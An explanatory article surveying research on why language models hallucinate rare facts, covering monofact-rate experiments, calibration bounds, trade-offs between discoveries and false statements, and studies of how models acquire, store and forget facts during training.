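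*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system which abstains on every question never hallucinates. It therefore treats the problem as a trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions. In the illustration with a 5 per cent error rate, a model that answered only when it was at least 99 per cent sure would withhold every birthday it had seen once, although 95 per cent of those dates are correct.

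A model also has to recognise which answers it has learned. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that when memory is limited, the most efficient way to store random facts can give some false statements the same high confidence as the true ones.

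## Experiments that vary the share of one-off facts

Nobody can test the 2024 bound on commercial chatbots, because the monofact rate of their training text is not known. But researchers who define a small set of facts and train a model on a sample from it know both the monofact rate and which of the model's statements are false.

Miao and Kearns, of the University of Pennsylvania, varied the share of one-off facts in film records and invented biographies. Their preprint appeared in 2025 and a revised version in February 2026. In November 2026, Uzunoglu and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, did the same with scientific data and counted the model's correct new statements as well as its false ones.

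### Film records with a chosen monofact rate

Each film record has six items in a fixed order: an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. Miao and Kearns took the records from IMDb, an online film database, using 20,000 in the preprint and 10,000 in the published version. In the preprint, they gave each film a repetition count and copied its record that many times. They then drew 5,000 records at random from the enlarged set, returning each one before the next draw.

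The repetition counts came from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a count exceeds x is proportional to x^(−γ). Most films get similar counts when γ is 4, but a few get enormous counts when γ is well below 1. The distribution is closely related to Zipf's law, because ranking the films by count gives a curve with an exponent of about 1/γ.

A heavier tail of repetition counts lowers the monofact rate. The tail here is the few films with huge counts, not the many rare items that "long tail" usually refers to. If all 20,000 films had the same count, about 78 per cent of the 5,000 draws would be films that came up only once. If 20 films instead made up half the pile, each would come up about 125 times, and only about 44 per cent of the draws would be one-offs.

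The preprint's monofact rates ranged from about zero to about 80 per cent with Pareto counts. Miao and Kearns also drew counts from a bell curve, which kept the rate between 70 and 90 per cent because no film appeared far more often than the others.

The experiment used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each trained model generated 5,000 records, and any record that didn't match a real film on the full list counted as a hallucination. A real film therefore didn't count as a hallucination even if it was missing from the model's training sample.

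In the published version, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent as the monofact rate went from 0 to 100 per cent. The preprint showed a similar trend, with hallucination reaching about 45 per cent at a monofact rate of 80 per cent. The correlation was much weaker when the number of times each fact appeared in the training data followed a bell curve, but the monofact rates in that case covered too narrow a range to be very informative.

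### How a bigram model invents a film

A bigram model goes wrong where two records share an item. Suppose the training data contain only *Dune: Part Two* (2024) and *Star Wars* (1977), and the two records share nothing except the genre, science fiction. Whichever film the model starts with, it has forgotten the title by the time it reaches the genre. It then picks a year according to how often each year followed "Science Fiction" in the data. These are the results for different numbers of copies:

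| Copies of *Dune: Part Two* | Copies of *Star Wars* | False records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 44% |
| 10 | 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |

In the last row the monofact rate is zero, yet half the model's records are false. Errors become rarer when one film dominates, because the model then usually starts with that film and finishes with its year. Lowering γ makes the counts more uneven and monofacts rarer, so the film experiments can't separate the two effects. Miao and Kearns suggest that uneven counts explain much of the pattern by strengthening the model's memory of particular pairs of items.

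The bigram model makes errors by mixing up films that are in its data, whereas the calibrated model in the theorem writes falsehoods because some facts are missing from its data. Miao and Kearns report that models that use more of the preceding text hallucinate less, other things being equal, although the relationship with the monofact rate remains. The slope of about one half therefore probably reflects the choice of model and records, and there is no reason to expect it in a large language model.

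The slope isn't a direct test of the bound either, because the bound subtracts miscalibration. In the preprint, the hallucination rate was 45 per cent at a monofact rate of 80 per cent. With 5,000 training records and 99 per cent confidence, the allowance for sampling error is about 9 percentage points, although Miao and Kearns treat it as negligible. The bound then holds only if miscalibration is at least 26 points. They found that miscalibration was higher at higher monofact rates, which could explain why hallucination rose more slowly than the monofact rate. A direct test would subtract each model's miscalibration from its monofact rate and check whether any model hallucinated less than the bound allows. Miao and Kearns say they treat the bound as an approximation and study how changes in each term affect hallucination.

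They also tested a large model, Google's Gemini, without training it. They gave it more than 1,000 invented statements in a single prompt and checked the statements it produced. Each invented statement described two made-up characters who met on a numbered day to discuss a secret message from a cave, and ended with the message, a random string of characters. Since no pattern predicts a random string, Gemini could only be right by copying. When the number of times each statement appeared followed a Pareto distribution, hallucination rose steadily as the monofact rate went from 10 to 90 per cent. When the counts followed a bell curve, there was no relationship. The Pareto result shows that Gemini made up more when fewer statements were repeated in the prompt, but it does not show what a model retains from training.

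### Repeating a few examples on purpose

Under the theorem, a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less, so Miao and Kearns tried to reduce hallucination by miscalibrating the bigram model. In the preprint, they added one extra copy of some of the 5,000 training records to the model's counts. These copies don't change which films appeared once in the original sample, so the monofact rate stays fixed.

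Adding copies of the first 312 records raised miscalibration sharply. Hallucination fell as more copies were added, by up to half in the data sets with high monofact rates. Miscalibration returned to its starting level once all 5,000 records had been doubled, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged. Likewise, in the two-film example, a second copy of one film reduces the share of false records from 50 to 44 per cent, and a second copy of the other brings it back to 50.

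For the published version, they repeated the experiment with neural networks. They fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, language models that Google and OpenAI released in 2019, on invented biographies with monofact rates from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Late in training, they picked 5 per cent of the examples and repeated each ten times, so that these made up about a third of the training data in that stage. In T5-small, the smallest version of T5, this cut hallucination by about 40 per cent without reducing accuracy.

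In GPT-2, by contrast, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent, repeating them late increased it, and doing both brought no benefit. The theorem doesn't predict an effect of timing, since it only gives a minimum hallucination rate. GPT-2 is also more like today's chatbots than T5 is, since GPT-2 and the chatbots write by predicting the next token from all the earlier ones, whereas T5 uses a separate network to read the input. The larger effect seen in T5 may therefore be less likely to carry over to today's chatbots.

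Miao and Kearns attribute the reduction to a shift in confidence. Repetition moves probability from the many statements that the model treats as unlikely to those it treats as very likely. If most false statements are among the unlikely ones, the model generates fewer of them. In the two-film example, with ten copies of *Dune: Part Two* and one of *Star Wars*, the model generates fewer falsehoods, but about 91 per cent of its records start with *Dune: Part Two*.

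They acknowledge this risk and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They advise developers to check carefully which examples they emphasise, and leave the comparison between targeted and random choices of examples to future work.

### The challenge to deduplication

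Developers remove duplicate text partly so that models learn general patterns instead of memorising particular passages. Miao and Kearns argue that removing as many duplicates as possible may not always be best, and that developers could bring back selected duplicates in the final stage of fine-tuning.

Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they repeated accurate records in a single format, while the duplicates on the web include advertisements, boilerplate and copied mistakes. They didn't compare a model trained on deduplicated web text with one trained on the original. They also say that too much repetition could harm skills that depend on rules, such as adding 17 and 38 or counting the letters in a word, but they didn't test this.

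Some developers already bring duplicates back, for other reasons. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline for preparing web text in many languages that keeps one copy of each duplicated document and records how many copies there were. The developers then repeat some documents up to ten times, giving the most weight to the groups from which their quality filters removed the smallest share. They call this "rehydration" and report that it produces better models. They also describe an earlier scheme that simply gave more repeats to documents with more copies, from three repeats for documents with a few copies to ten for those with more than 1,000.

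Rehydration tends to favour text that many websites copied, since the number of copies is a clue to quality. It doesn't particularly favour an obituary that appeared once. The better results show that complete deduplication isn't always best for a model's general performance, but they don't show that repetition reduces false statements about rare facts.

### Other tests of the bound

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues write that Miao and Kearns's work "largely corroborates" the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Miao and Kearns thank Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the 2024 theorem, for discussions, and the two also reviewed the published paper. They were well placed to spot a misreading of their theorem, but their endorsement isn't independent support for it.

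*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) applies the bigram design to differentially private training, which limits how much any single document can influence a model. Such training also disturbs calibration, and the study examines how this affects hallucination. Extra copies make a model more likely to reproduce a record, while privacy protections make it less likely to, so the two kinds of miscalibration could change the hallucination rate in opposite directions.

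If the training data contain every true fact, the missing mass is zero, and the theorem does not imply that a calibrated model will hallucinate. Guo and Li studied this case by training small neural networks on random strings and adapting larger models to invented ID numbers and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. As their proof about limited memory predicts, the models tended to assign high confidence to the true items and to some false ones.

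Guo and Li proved that a system that accepts every true item and wrongly accepts a small share ε of the false ones needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per true item, so halving the error rate requires one more bit per fact. They also found that giving true items more weight in training increased hallucination, which shows that emphasising true statements isn't a reliable remedy. This doesn't contradict the T5 result, which came from repeating 5 per cent of the facts rather than weighting all facts more heavily against falsehoods.

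Miscalibration is hard to measure in a real model, but the innovation rate that Das and Srivastava use depends only on the model and its training data. An experimenter can sample statements from the model and count those that are not in the data. Uzunoglu and colleagues measured a share of this kind, then separated the true statements from the false ones.

### Correct guesses about things never seen

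Under the regularity assumption, all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true, so a model has almost no chance of guessing a new truth. Scientists do better because known chemistry makes some untried compounds much more plausible than others.

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore drop the assumption for a set of plausible candidates that they call the frontier. Given the training data, each candidate's chance of being true lies between α and β, which are both between 0 and 1. The old assumption still applies to the vast number of implausible statements beyond the frontier. A discovery is a true statement that the training data don't contain.

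Let γ now stand for the average chance that a frontier candidate is true, weighted by how often the model writes each candidate. The exchange rate between discoveries and hallucinations on the frontier is then

expected discoveries / expected hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ)

| Average chance of being true | Discoveries for every 100 hallucinations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 100 |
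| 80% | 400 |

The first row shows what a model would achieve by guessing strangers' birthdays. Making fewer errors per discovery requires candidates that the data already make likely, which Uzunoglu and colleagues associate with incremental science. More ambitious guesses bring more errors for each success. For a given γ, a model can't make more discoveries without also making more false statements.

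They also prove a ceiling and a floor for the total probability that a model gives to discoveries. With a large training set and very many falsehoods for every fact, these are approximately

expected discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + miscalibration)

expected discovery ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − miscalibration)

Here ρ is the share of the model's new statements that come from beyond the frontier. The proofs also assume that no group of statements used to measure calibration contains both frontier candidates and statements from the training data.

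Suppose the monofact rate is 0.30, miscalibration is 0.05, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4. The ceiling is then 0.175 and the floor is 0.015. Raising the monofact rate to 0.40 raises the ceiling to 0.225 and the floor to 0.021, but a model's discovery rate could still fall from 0.17 to 0.03 without breaking either limit. The theorems therefore make it plausible that more one-off items lead to more discoveries, but they don't prove it, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

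### New materials and DNA edits

In the materials experiment, the model has to give the exact formula of a compound. The prompt lists the compound's elements, properties such as stability, and the position of each atom, but not which element each atom is. One prompt lists iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony, along with 36 positions. The correct answer is MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆, which has 36 atoms.

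Uzunoglu and colleagues took the training examples from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and tested the models on formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. They used two models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, whose own training data ended before both dates.

A monofact in this experiment is a combination of elements that appears once in the training set. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so if the training set includes both, that combination is not a monofact, even if each compound appears only once. The monofact rate therefore depends on how often combinations of elements repeat in the training set.

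The researchers built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points, making three sets of 10,000 examples at each rate. The models trained first on these sets, then on another 4,000 examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the reasoning after seeing the correct formula. At every rate, the models saw the same number of examples and saw each one once.

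The genomics experiment used DNA sequences of 200 bases. The model had to find the single edit that would produce given changes in gene-regulating activity in three human cell lines. A sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no stretch of more than 150 bases with any other in the training set. The first stage had 20,000 examples in each set. Because this data set was newer than the models' own training data, Uzunoglu and colleagues held back random examples for the test.

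A discovery in either experiment means reproducing the recorded answer exactly, so a different compound that also met the requirements would count as wrong. Discoveries increased with the monofact rate in both fields, for both models and after both stages, whether the model had one attempt or sixteen. These are the shares of materials that gpt-oss-20b found within sixteen attempts:

| Monofact rate | With atom positions | Without atom positions |
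|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The gain from the lowest monofact rate to the highest is 6.5 percentage points with the atom positions and 6.7 without them. Most of it comes in the upper half of the range, and the small increases between 0 and 50 per cent could be due to chance. More reasoning at test time raised the number of discoveries, but discoveries still rose with the monofact rate.

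### Other explanations for the discoveries

A training set in which every combination of elements appears once also covers more combinations, and this variety could explain the increase in discoveries. To control for it, Uzunoglu and colleagues made training sets that each had 10,000 examples covering 5,000 combinations, and varied the monofact rate from 0 to 40 per cent. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate, so the number of combinations can't be the whole explanation.

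But with that number fixed, raising the monofact rate also changes how often the other combinations are repeated. At a monofact rate of zero, each of the 5,000 combinations has two examples. At 40 per cent, 4,000 combinations have one example and the other 1,000 have six. The extra training on those 1,000 combinations might have helped the models, and the experiment can't rule this out.

The way Uzunoglu and colleagues selected their data also weakens the connection with the theory. They picked examples from a fixed database to reach each monofact rate, so the rate doesn't estimate how much of the database is missing from the chosen set. Miao and Kearns changed how common each film was and then drew a random sample, so their monofact rate still estimated the missing mass.

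A simpler explanation may account for part of the result. About 72 per cent of the test materials had combinations of elements that never appeared in training. Training on one-off items repeatedly exposes a model to new combinations, which prepares it for such a test. This would make the items useful even if they gave no information about the missing mass.

The model seems to need examples from the field it is searching. When DNA data was added to the materials data, a higher share of one-off DNA sequences generally improved the search for materials, though not at every step. Models trained only on the DNA data found far fewer materials, and the share of one-off sequences made no difference.

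### When discoveries and hallucinations rise together

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b on materials from the 2024 database that weren't in its training set. As the monofact rate rose, the model wrote more formulas that were absent from its training data, both correct and false, as the exchange rate predicts. When they tested it on its own training examples, where every right answer was already in the data, only the false formulas increased.

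The results for the 2025 materials were different. At every monofact rate, 98 to 99 per cent of the model's formulas were absent from its training data, so that share could hardly rise. With more one-off items in training, more of these formulas were correct and fewer were false. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the database, since the mix of elements in the 2025 materials differed much more from the training data than the mix in the unused 2024 materials did. Their theorems cover only new statements from the same source as the training data.

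One-off items can therefore be associated with more or less hallucination, depending on the task. A film's genre barely narrows down its year, so a bigram model that departs from its training records is nearly always wrong. But a compound's elements and atom positions rule out most formulas. When the prompt gave only the elements, gpt-oss-20b found 13.9 per cent of the 2025 materials at the highest monofact rate, half as many as with the full description.

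Repeating the training data also has different effects in the two studies. Uzunoglu and colleagues made three or five passes over the same examples in the second stage of training, which left the original monofact rate unchanged. Discoveries then no longer increased with the monofact rate. The extra passes helped at low monofact rates, but a single pass worked best at high ones, where repetition had damaged calibration most. Staying close to the training data reduces mistakes in generated biographies, but a model used to find new materials has to go beyond that data.

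## What training experiments show about learning a fact from few exposures

A real network changes only slightly each time it processes a text, whereas an ideal learner can memorise a birthday from a single mention. Training adjusts the model after each batch, a group of texts processed together. The main experiment in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) used batches of about 4.2 million tokens, so one sentence about one person had very little influence on the adjustment.

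The researchers used OLMo, a family of language models whose developers published the training text and many intermediate versions. They took partly trained versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continued the original training, adding 120 passages written by GPT-4 about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 updates apart, either in identical words or reworded each time. After every update, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right ending of test sentences about the passages.

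### What one exposure adds and how it fades

The probability of the right ending rose within a few updates of each exposure, then declined. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for rewordings, and smallest for sentences that combined several of its facts. The first exposure raised the log probability most, and later ones raised it by roughly equal amounts. At the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. A version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion.

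Each equal gain in log probability multiplies the probability by the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that each exposure adds 1 to the natural logarithm. The probability that a model gives a woman's true birthday would rise from 1 in 365 to about 1 in 134 after one exposure, so the model would still almost certainly give another date. Five exposures with no forgetting would raise the probability to about 41 per cent.

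But models forget, because later updates on other text partly undo the change. Chang and colleagues found that the share of the gain that remains falls by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates since the last exposure grows tenfold. For the middle version tested of the 7-billion-parameter model, after training on ten identical copies, that amount was about 25 percentage points. Their fitted line implies about 60 per cent of the gain is left after 100 updates and 35 per cent after 1,000.

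Extending the line until nothing is left gives the number of tokens after which the model has lost the whole gain. These are the results for sentences in the original wording:

| Model and batch size | After ten identical copies | After ten rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, normal batches | 105 billion | 234 billion |
| 7 billion parameters, batches one-sixteenth the size | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion |
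| 1 billion parameters, normal batches | 40 billion | 13 billion |

The first and last rows are long extrapolations, since Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens. Both are also estimates for facts with ten exposures, so they don't directly describe a monofact.

Chang and colleagues propose a learnability threshold. If a fact comes up again before its last gain has faded, the gains accumulate until the model gives the right answer. If the gap is longer, each gain is lost before the next mention, however long training lasts. Taken literally, the table's first row implies that a fact in a collection of ten trillion tokens would need between about 43 and 95 evenly spaced mentions. For the version at 1.5 trillion tokens, which trained with a lower learning rate, the range is 9 to 26. These figures are too rough to use as a rule, and Chang and colleagues expect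 the threshold to differ between kinds of facts. They measured only probabilities, not whether the model answered questions correctly.

A larger experiment, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that the gaps between exposures matter. It trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, with biographies, book passages and other texts inserted up to 256 times each. For a given number of copies, models memorised a text better in the smaller collection than in the larger one, where the copies were further apart. In further runs, the 1-billion-parameter model could forget texts that appeared only early in training. A fact that appears only once is therefore most likely to be retained if it appears near the end of training.

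### The plateau before recall

A model also has to learn how to look up facts about people before it can recall any. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this with invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of residence. Their standard model had 44 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. A program wrote a new biography each time a person came up, and the researchers tested the model with sentence patterns it hadn't seen used for that person, so it couldn't answer correctly by copying a memorised sentence.

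Learning went through three phases. The model first learned how common each answer was overall, for example which universities came up most often. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible without information about any individual. It began to connect people with their details only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

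During the plateau, the model was developing its attention patterns, which determine how much it uses each earlier word when it predicts the next one. To predict a birthplace, it has to use the name at the start of the sentence, but at first it mostly used the words that showed what kind of answer should come next. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns from one that had finished learning, and the plateau disappeared.

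The plateau is shorter when some people appear in the training data more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the person at rank r proportional to r^(−a). With 16,000 training steps, the plateau was shortest when a was between 0.6 and 0.8, a somewhat more even distribution than Zipf's law. Seeing the frequent people repeatedly lets the model develop a way of looking up facts, which it can then use for everyone else. But after the plateau, the uneven distribution slows learning because the least frequent people appear so rarely.

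The best distribution therefore depends on how long the model trains. With many people and few steps, the plateau takes up much of the training, and the model learns more by the end if the distribution is more uneven. Zucchet and colleagues got even better results by training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. A long-tailed distribution can help a model learn rare facts, provided those facts appear often enough later in training.

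### Wrong answers about strangers

When the model began to recall facts about people in its training data, it also began to give overconfident wrong answers about people not in the data. Before that, its predictions for people not in the data had matched the overall frequencies of the answers, which is the best possible prediction without information about the person. Zucchet and colleagues found that the model was still less confident about these people than about those in its training data, so its confidence gave some indication of whether a person had appeared there.

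The model was probably overconfident because its training data repeated the same people, so log loss did little to discourage confident guesses about people it hadn't seen. Web text constantly introduces new people, so the problem should be smaller in ordinary pretraining. The experiment is still relevant to developers who train repeatedly on a small set of facts.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained the finished model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people but learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial loss. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, which store the associations between names and details. Adding rare facts after pretraining can therefore make a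 model lose facts it had already learned.

### How many facts a model can hold

A separate limit is how much a model can store, which researchers measure in bits. Identifying one of 365 equally likely birthdays takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented biographies in which each person's details amount to 47.6 bits. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 20 million people and calculated from the log loss how many bits each model had stored.

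With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter at best, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter at best. The 2-bit figure held for models of many shapes, and also after the researchers rounded each parameter to 8 bits. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

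The estimate doesn't show that a 7-billion model trained on the web would know all of this. Even the lower figure assumes 100 exposures, a hundred times as many as a monofact gets. The biographies were also the only text. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk text for every useful one, the models stored much less useful knowledge:

| Exposures to each useful fact | Reduction in useful knowledge stored |
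|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold |
| 600 | 1.5-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold |

The junk text reduced storage of the rarest facts the most. When each useful text started with a special marker, the reduction at 100 exposures fell from 20-fold to 2-fold. A website's name might serve the same purpose, because a model could learn that text from an encyclopedia is worth storing.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that such estimates are too low because earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and tuned their settings too little. (Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network.) They gave small one-layer models up to 40,000 exposures and searched for the narrowest model that could memorise every fact in a set. A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token.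 For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

The logarithmic result is less of a departure from 2 bits per parameter than it seems, because it concerns the width and the rest of the network. In the experiment, each person, place or other item also has its own row in a table of parameters, and that table grows with the number of facts. The model's total capacity is still limited, since P parameters of 16 bits each can't hold more than 16P bits of random facts. The result shows that measured capacity depends heavily on training, but 40,000 exposures are far more than a rare fact receives.

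In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on real facts, such as the names of the tracks on an album. The facts came from a database in which each one appears once, so one pass through the data was one exposure. They then tested whether the models could complete facts from the training data. The models needed at least 20 passes to get close to the lowest error rate for their size. On the smallest data set, with about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model, which was about ten times the size the usual guidelines recommended for that amount of text, still got about 5 per cent wrong.

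Lack of space probably doesn't explain those last errors, because at 1 bit per parameter, a 1.6-billion-parameter model has room for about 250 bits per fact, whereas a 3-million-parameter model has room for less than half a bit. Much of the remaining error came from sampling. When Hron and colleagues made the model always pick the most probable token instead, the error rate dropped to about 1.5 per cent, but the model then named fewer of the answers to questions with several, such as who wrote a paper with many authors.

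### Why frequent facts come first

If a model can't store everything, log loss favours the facts that come up most often. Suppose a collection mentions 100,000 people, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, and the model has to predict a person's 47.6 bits of details at every mention. Storing a person's details takes up the same space whoever it is. But the saving in log loss is 47.6 bits at each mention, so it is 100,000 times as large for the most common person as for the rarest. The best use of limited space is to start at the top of the list and work down until the space runs out. At 2 bits per parameter, this gives:

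| Parameters | People stored | Share of people | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 21,000 | 21% | 87% |
| 1 million | 42,000 | 42% | 93% |
| 2 million | 84,000 | 84% | 99% |

Adding a second million parameters doubles the number of people the model can answer questions about correctly, but the added people account for only about 6 per cent of all mentions. A developer who looks only at the average loss could easily decide that the larger model isn't worth the cost. But a user who asks about everyone on the list equally often would get a correct answer from the smaller model only 42 per cent of the time.

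Every fact in this example is in the training data, so any false answers about the other 58,000 people would add to the errors covered by the theorem about monofacts. The example also understates the difficulty of learning rare facts, because it assumes that a rarely mentioned person is as easy to store as a frequently mentioned one.

Different kinds of text compete for a model's capacity in the same way. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, a 2025 study, examined mixtures of web text and a smaller collection dense with facts. It compares training a model to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. Capacity should go to the facts only if it reduces the loss more there than on web text. When the dense collection makes up less than a certain share of the mixture, it never does, and a small model may learn almost nothing from the collection. Slightly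 raising the share, or the size of the model, can then produce a sudden improvement.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, propose training the model on fewer facts. Talwar explained in a conference talk that when the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model stores less than its capacity allows, and that a power law in fact frequencies makes this worse. Training may spread the model's capacity over too many facts and leave many of them half learned. The proposed method uses the training loss to select data, limiting the number of facts and evening out their frequencies. The model then learns nothing about some people so that it can be right about more of the others.

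### Rewriting facts

A developer who wants a model to learn a particular rare fact can include it more often in the training data, but repeating the same sentence has a drawback. Allen-Zhu and Li describe earlier work of theirs in which models that saw each person's biography in only one wording could recite it but could answer almost no questions about the person. Rewriting the biography in many forms lets the model use the fact in other ways, such as comparing two people's ages.

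Training on reworded versions of a fact takes up little or no extra space in the model. Allen-Zhu and Li had LLaMA2, a language model from Meta, write 40 versions of each biography and trained on these for 25 passes, again giving 1,000 exposures. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, nearly the same as with other biographies. Models trained 1,000 times on one fixed version stored slightly less than those given a new version almost every time, because they used some of their capacity to memorise sentence structures.

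Chang and colleagues observed the effect during ordinary pretraining, using invented passages. At first, identical copies raised the probability of the right ending more than rewordings did, even in reworded test sentences, but the 7-billion-parameter model mostly forgot the copies faster. By the end of the run, copies and rewordings had produced similar gains, so the main advantage of rewording in this experiment was that the model did almost as well on new wordings as on the original one.

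The most obvious drawback of rewriting documents is the extra computing it requires. Forty versions of every document in a ten-trillion-token collection would total 400 trillion tokens, so developers have to choose which documents to rewrite. The rewriting program also makes mistakes, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that LLaMA2 sometimes added false details. If the model being trained already holds as many facts as it can, the new ones may displace others.

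Rewriting can also make a model too confident in a fact. Forty rewrites of one obituary add no independent evidence, but the model may treat them as forty separate sources. If the obituary has the wrong date, the rewrites help the model learn the error.

### What larger models can and cannot fix

More parameters can't supply information that isn't in the training data. When Hron and colleagues tested models on facts held out of the training data, models of every size got at least half of them wrong. Training for more than about 20 passes tended to increase these errors, even as it reduced errors on facts the models had seen. A larger model is also no better able to detect a wrong date in the only obituary of a woman.

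Making a model larger most directly eases limits on how much it can store. In experiments by Hron and colleagues, larger models trained on the same set of facts made fewer errors. But when a model of fixed size had to learn ten times as many facts in the same number of passes, its error rate rose. A developer who adds more text full of one-off facts may therefore need a larger model to keep the error rate from rising.

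Gains fade because of optimisation, the process that adjusts the parameters, so a model may have room for a fact and still lose it between exposures. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, find that larger models do better here too. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, the rarest of which appeared about once in every ten batches.

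Huang and colleagues varied the gap between exposures while keeping the total number of examples fixed. They presented one example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to a hundred in every hundredth. Longer gaps gave worse results. In a simplified version of the experiment, small models learned a little from each group of examples and lost it before the next, while large models kept part of it and built on it. They explain that a large model can learn the common tasks almost completely, after which those tasks cause only weak updates that barely disturb what the model has learned about the rare ones. In a small model, the common tasks keep competing with the rare ones for the same parameters.

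These tasks followed rules, so a model could work out examples it hadn't seen, which isn't possible with strangers' birthdays. The results still agree with those of Chang and colleagues, whose larger model gained more from each exposure and, by their estimates, took longer to lose that gain. A larger model should therefore need fewer mentions of a fact, but neither study shows that it would reliably recall a birthday after a single mention.

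Size helps less with the plateau. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, its length depended more on the distribution of people than on the number of parameters. Size may not solve problems of recall either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of a set of Wikipedia pages. Leading models had stored the rare facts nearly as often as the popular ones but had more trouble recalling them, so lack of space is no longer the main obstacle for facts like these. But even a little-viewed Wikipedia page may have many copies elsewhere on the web, so the result doesn't show that models store what they have read only once.

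## How models' factual accuracy tracks the number of mentions

Researchers who train a model on invented biographies choose how often each fact appears. To study real facts, they need a model whose training text is public, so they can count each fact's mentions and compare the counts with the model's answers. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) was among the first papers to do this for models with billions of parameters.

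The researchers ran an entity-linking program over 2.1 terabytes of mostly English text, including the English part of BLOOM's training text. BLOOM is a family of open models from 2022 with up to 176 billion parameters. For each question in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the researchers counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the answer. For example, a document counts toward "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentions Dante and Florence.

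The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent of those with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in documents added about ten percentage points. Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was right over four times as often as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

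For pairs that shared fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents about just one of the two, such as Dante or Florence. A model seems to need text that connects them.

A relevant document doesn't always state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions. Only 33 per cent of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27 per cent had some useful information. A page might, for example, name the architect of the Chrysler Building without mentioning that it was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. If the same share held at every frequency, only about three of a question's ten relevant documents would contain the answer. The results therefore can't show how often BLOOM answered correctly when its training text stated a fact exactly once.

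### Removing the documents

Rare facts might be harder for a reason other than rarity. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human answers to Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. These people had the background text in front of them, so the result shows that questions about rare facts aren't harder to understand, but it doesn't test whether the facts are as easy to memorise.

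In a second test, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then picked 100 trivia questions at each level of frequency and deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30 per cent of C4. When they trained a new model on the rest, accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the original C4.

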